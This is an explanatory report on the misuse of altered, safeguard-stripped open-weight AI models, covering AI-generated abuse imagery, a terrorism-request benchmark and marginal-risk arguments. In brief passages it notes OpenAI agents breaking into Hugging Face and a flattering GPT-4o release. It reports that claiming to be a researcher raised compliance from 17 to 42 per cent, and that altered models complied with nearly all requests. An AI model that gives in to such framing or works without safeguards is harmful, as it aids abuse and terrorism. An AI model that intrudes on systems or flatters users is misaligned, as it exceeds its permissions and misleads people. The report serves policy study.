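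The number of new applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began months before the jump in altered models, so the supply of altered models had apparently not been limiting the number of applications. 10a Labs links the rise to software that made any model easy to install.

### Documented misuse

The best-documented harm involves image models. Bengio and colleagues reported in November 2025 that altered open-weight image models had become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Offenders can fine-tune such a model on photographs of real abuse, which victimises the same children again.

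The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material and has it removed, counted 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos of this kind in 2025 (*AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse*, 2026). Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 6,310 images for the first half of 2026, against 4,512 for the whole of 2025.

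The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* cautions that the charity's totals depend on where its analysts look and what the public reports. More searching could easily explain a 40 per cent rise, but it is much less likely to explain a 260-fold rise in videos, which came in the same year that many more open-weight video models became available.

For language models, there is better evidence of what altered versions will answer than of what people have done with the answers. In July 2026, the organisation Tech Against Terrorism published a pilot benchmark that put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Four were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two altered versions published by third parties. Graders judged that about a third of the nearly 2,500 answers gave meaningful help beyond what an ordinary web search would turn up.

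The models refused outright 57 per cent of the time. Another 15 per cent of the time, they warned that the request was dangerous but still answered it. They complied with 17 per cent of requests that stated a harmful purpose, and with 42 per cent of the same requests when the user claimed to be a researcher.

Unaltered open models were not consistently worse than closed ones. Anthropic's Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best. The two altered models complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Two models are too few to estimate a general rate for altered models, though the results are in line with Sokhansanj's 80 per cent. The pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. It also allowed only one question per conversation, so a persistent user would probably have got more out of the models that refused.

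Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of plots and attacks in which someone used AI for practical help. By July 2026 it had more than 30 cases, linked to over 70 deaths. The published total doesn't separate downloaded models from hosted ones, so it can't show whether any of the cases involved an altered model.

### Why known cases are a poor guide

Suppose that 1,000 people misuse a hosted model and another 1,000 misuse a downloaded one. The company running the hosted model finds 100 of the misusers through its logs, bans them and publishes a report. Police catch five more people in each group for other reasons. The public record then contains 105 cases involving the hosted model and five involving the downloaded one, although misuse was equally common. Anthropic could report possible bioweapons work with Claude because it saw the requests, but nobody can write the same report about a downloaded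 model.

Court cases come months or years after the conduct, and only when police examine a suspect's computer and recognise what the model was for. The abuse imagery is an exception because offenders share the pictures, so analysts can find them without seeing the computer that made them. A phishing email written with an altered model is harder to link to the model because it looks like any other phishing email.

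Download figures don't show how many people use a model. Sokhansanj points out that Hugging Face publishes downloads per repository, not per person. Someone who runs a model on a new cloud machine each morning may add a download every day, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to thousands of customers adds only one. Some repositories show no download figure.

Not every altered model is a case of misuse. People use them to write violent fiction, to test their own networks, or to avoid pointless refusals. Safeguards on closed models hindered Hugging Face when it investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Reading the surveys as counts of misuse would therefore exaggerate it, while the lists of known cases leave out most of it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel wrote in 2025 that they had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they did not think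 this showed that the models were safe.

### What can still be done after release

Nobody can recall a released model, but several kinds of pressure still work on some of the people who might use it.

| Lever | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Licence terms | Companies with a name and money to lose | Anonymous users and foreign armed forces |
| Removal by hosting sites | People who look in the usual places | Anyone who has a copy or knows another site |
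| Checks by cloud providers | People who must rent machines to run a large model | People whose model fits on their own computer |
| A better new model | Users who want the most capable one | Users who chose the old one because it doesn't refuse |

Licences have a weak record of controlling how models are used. Lin and colleagues examined the open models behind 52 web applications of this kind and found that the applications breached the licences of at least a quarter of those models. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbids.

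Hosting sites can do more. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face acts on altered models only when users report them and does not screen for them in advance. 10a Labs argues that acting against the few accounts that make most of the compressed copies would have more effect than acting against a thousand scattered producers. That is probably true in the short run, but much of the copying is automatic, and other people could take it over. One of the three accounts has also converted more than 26,000 models, nearly all of them ordinary, so removing it would mostly inconvenience people who have done nothing wrong. Other sites matter too, since a third of the models Lin and colleagues identified had already spread to five other platforms.

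Cloud providers can do more to limit the use of large altered models than small ones. At four bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up 4 gigabytes and runs on a laptop, and 41 per cent of the entries in 10a Labs' survey have between 3 and 8 billion. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with a trillion weights, would take up about 500 gigabytes. Few individuals can run that at home, so a provider could at least ask who wants to run an altered version and why. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large marketplace for hosted models, but that count leaves out customers who rent a bare machine and load their own files. Some providers also supply altered models themselves. 10a Labs describes a company that commissioned one and sells access to it.

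Newer models attract users. In July 2025, half of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, according to Özcan and colleagues. A developer who releases a safer and better model can therefore expect many honest users to switch to it. People who alter models also switch to newer ones. Models of Chinese origin, mostly from Alibaba's popular Qwen family, rose from 1 per cent of new uncensored repositories in early 2024 to 55 per cent in the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this to Qwen's wide use rather than a preference for Chinese models.

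Governments can prosecute individuals once police have identified them, and can also make the altered model itself illegal. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* calls for a European Union ban on models fine-tuned to make abuse imagery, the imagery itself, and instructions for producing it. Such a ban would give hosting sites a clear reason to remove these models. It would also be easier to draft than a ban on uncensored language models, because a model built to make abuse imagery has no legitimate use.

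A company that runs a closed model can correct or withdraw it for everyone, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o, but it can't take back the answers people already have. Malware that the model wrote still works after the company bans the user's account, and so does a student model trained on the original model's reasoning traces.

### The case for release

Much of the evidence on this subject comes from open models. Researchers could test whether filtering training data makes a model resistant to tampering, or measure how much of a novel a model has memorised, only because they had the weights. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek-R1 let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the frontier without its developer's permission. When more people examine a model, someone is more likely to find its flaws. Bengio and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed,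 and that attackers can study an open model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

Privacy is a more everyday reason. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines doesn't have to send patients' letters to another company. The same goes for a law firm, or a government that doesn't want a foreign supplier to read its drafts.

Open models also protect their users from the supplier's decisions. A company can change a closed model, raise its price or withdraw it, and can refuse to serve whole countries, as Anthropic has done. Someone who holds a model's weights can keep using them. Bengio and colleagues give the example of people whose language has too few speakers to interest a large developer, who can adapt an open model for themselves. The senators who criticised Meta over LLaMA accepted the argument about competition, and warned that concentrating AI in a few companies could stifle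 innovation and entrench the largest firms.

These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models are worth to an economy, so they had to argue from open-source software in general. They cite a GitHub count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects in 2024, about twice as many as the year before. Like the counts of altered models, this measures activity and not value. Both sides of the argument lack good data on private use, where most of the benefit and most of the harm would be.

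### What a release adds

Many defenders of open release say that the right question is not whether someone could misuse a model but how much the model adds to what that person can already do. Sayash Kapoor and other researchers set out a framework for this in 2024, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration took up the same idea in a report that year. They call the addition marginal risk:

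marginal risk = risk if the developer releases the model − risk if it does not.

If a library book and three existing models already give the same instructions, a fourth model that gives them adds almost nothing, however alarming its answer looks. This argument is useful because a list of harmful answers proves little without a comparison. It also fits the LLaMA leak, which gave everyone an unusually capable model. In June 2023, the senators could point to little additional harm from it. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it compared gpt-oss with other open models before releasing it.

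The result depends heavily on what one compares the model with. Tech Against Terrorism compared answers with web searches and found that a third of the answers added something. That is evidence about language models as a whole, but it doesn't show that any one of the 27 models made matters worse, since a user whom one model refused could have gone to another. A new open model adds little by being easy to alter, because altered models are already in circulation. It can add ability, so it makes the most difference when it is well ahead of every other open model.

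In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI's reasoning about gpt-oss for relying on a moving target and on the company's own framework, with no outside oversight. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed the release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba had published models of similar ability without comparable tests. Each new model becomes part of the baseline against which the next is judged. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI warned that small increases in risk can add up. If ten releases in a row each raise the risk by 10%, it ends up about 2.6 times as high as at the start.

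An answer that was right in 2023 can also become wrong as models improve. A model that repeats what is in textbooks adds little to what a search engine provides. One that points out a user's mistakes and suggests the next step adds more, even if every fact it uses is public. Video models may already have gone through such a change. While they were poor, the Internet Watch Foundation found 13 abuse videos in a year, so a study of the marginal risk of open video models in 2024 would have had very little to measure. Once good models were free to download, the foundation found thousands of videos.
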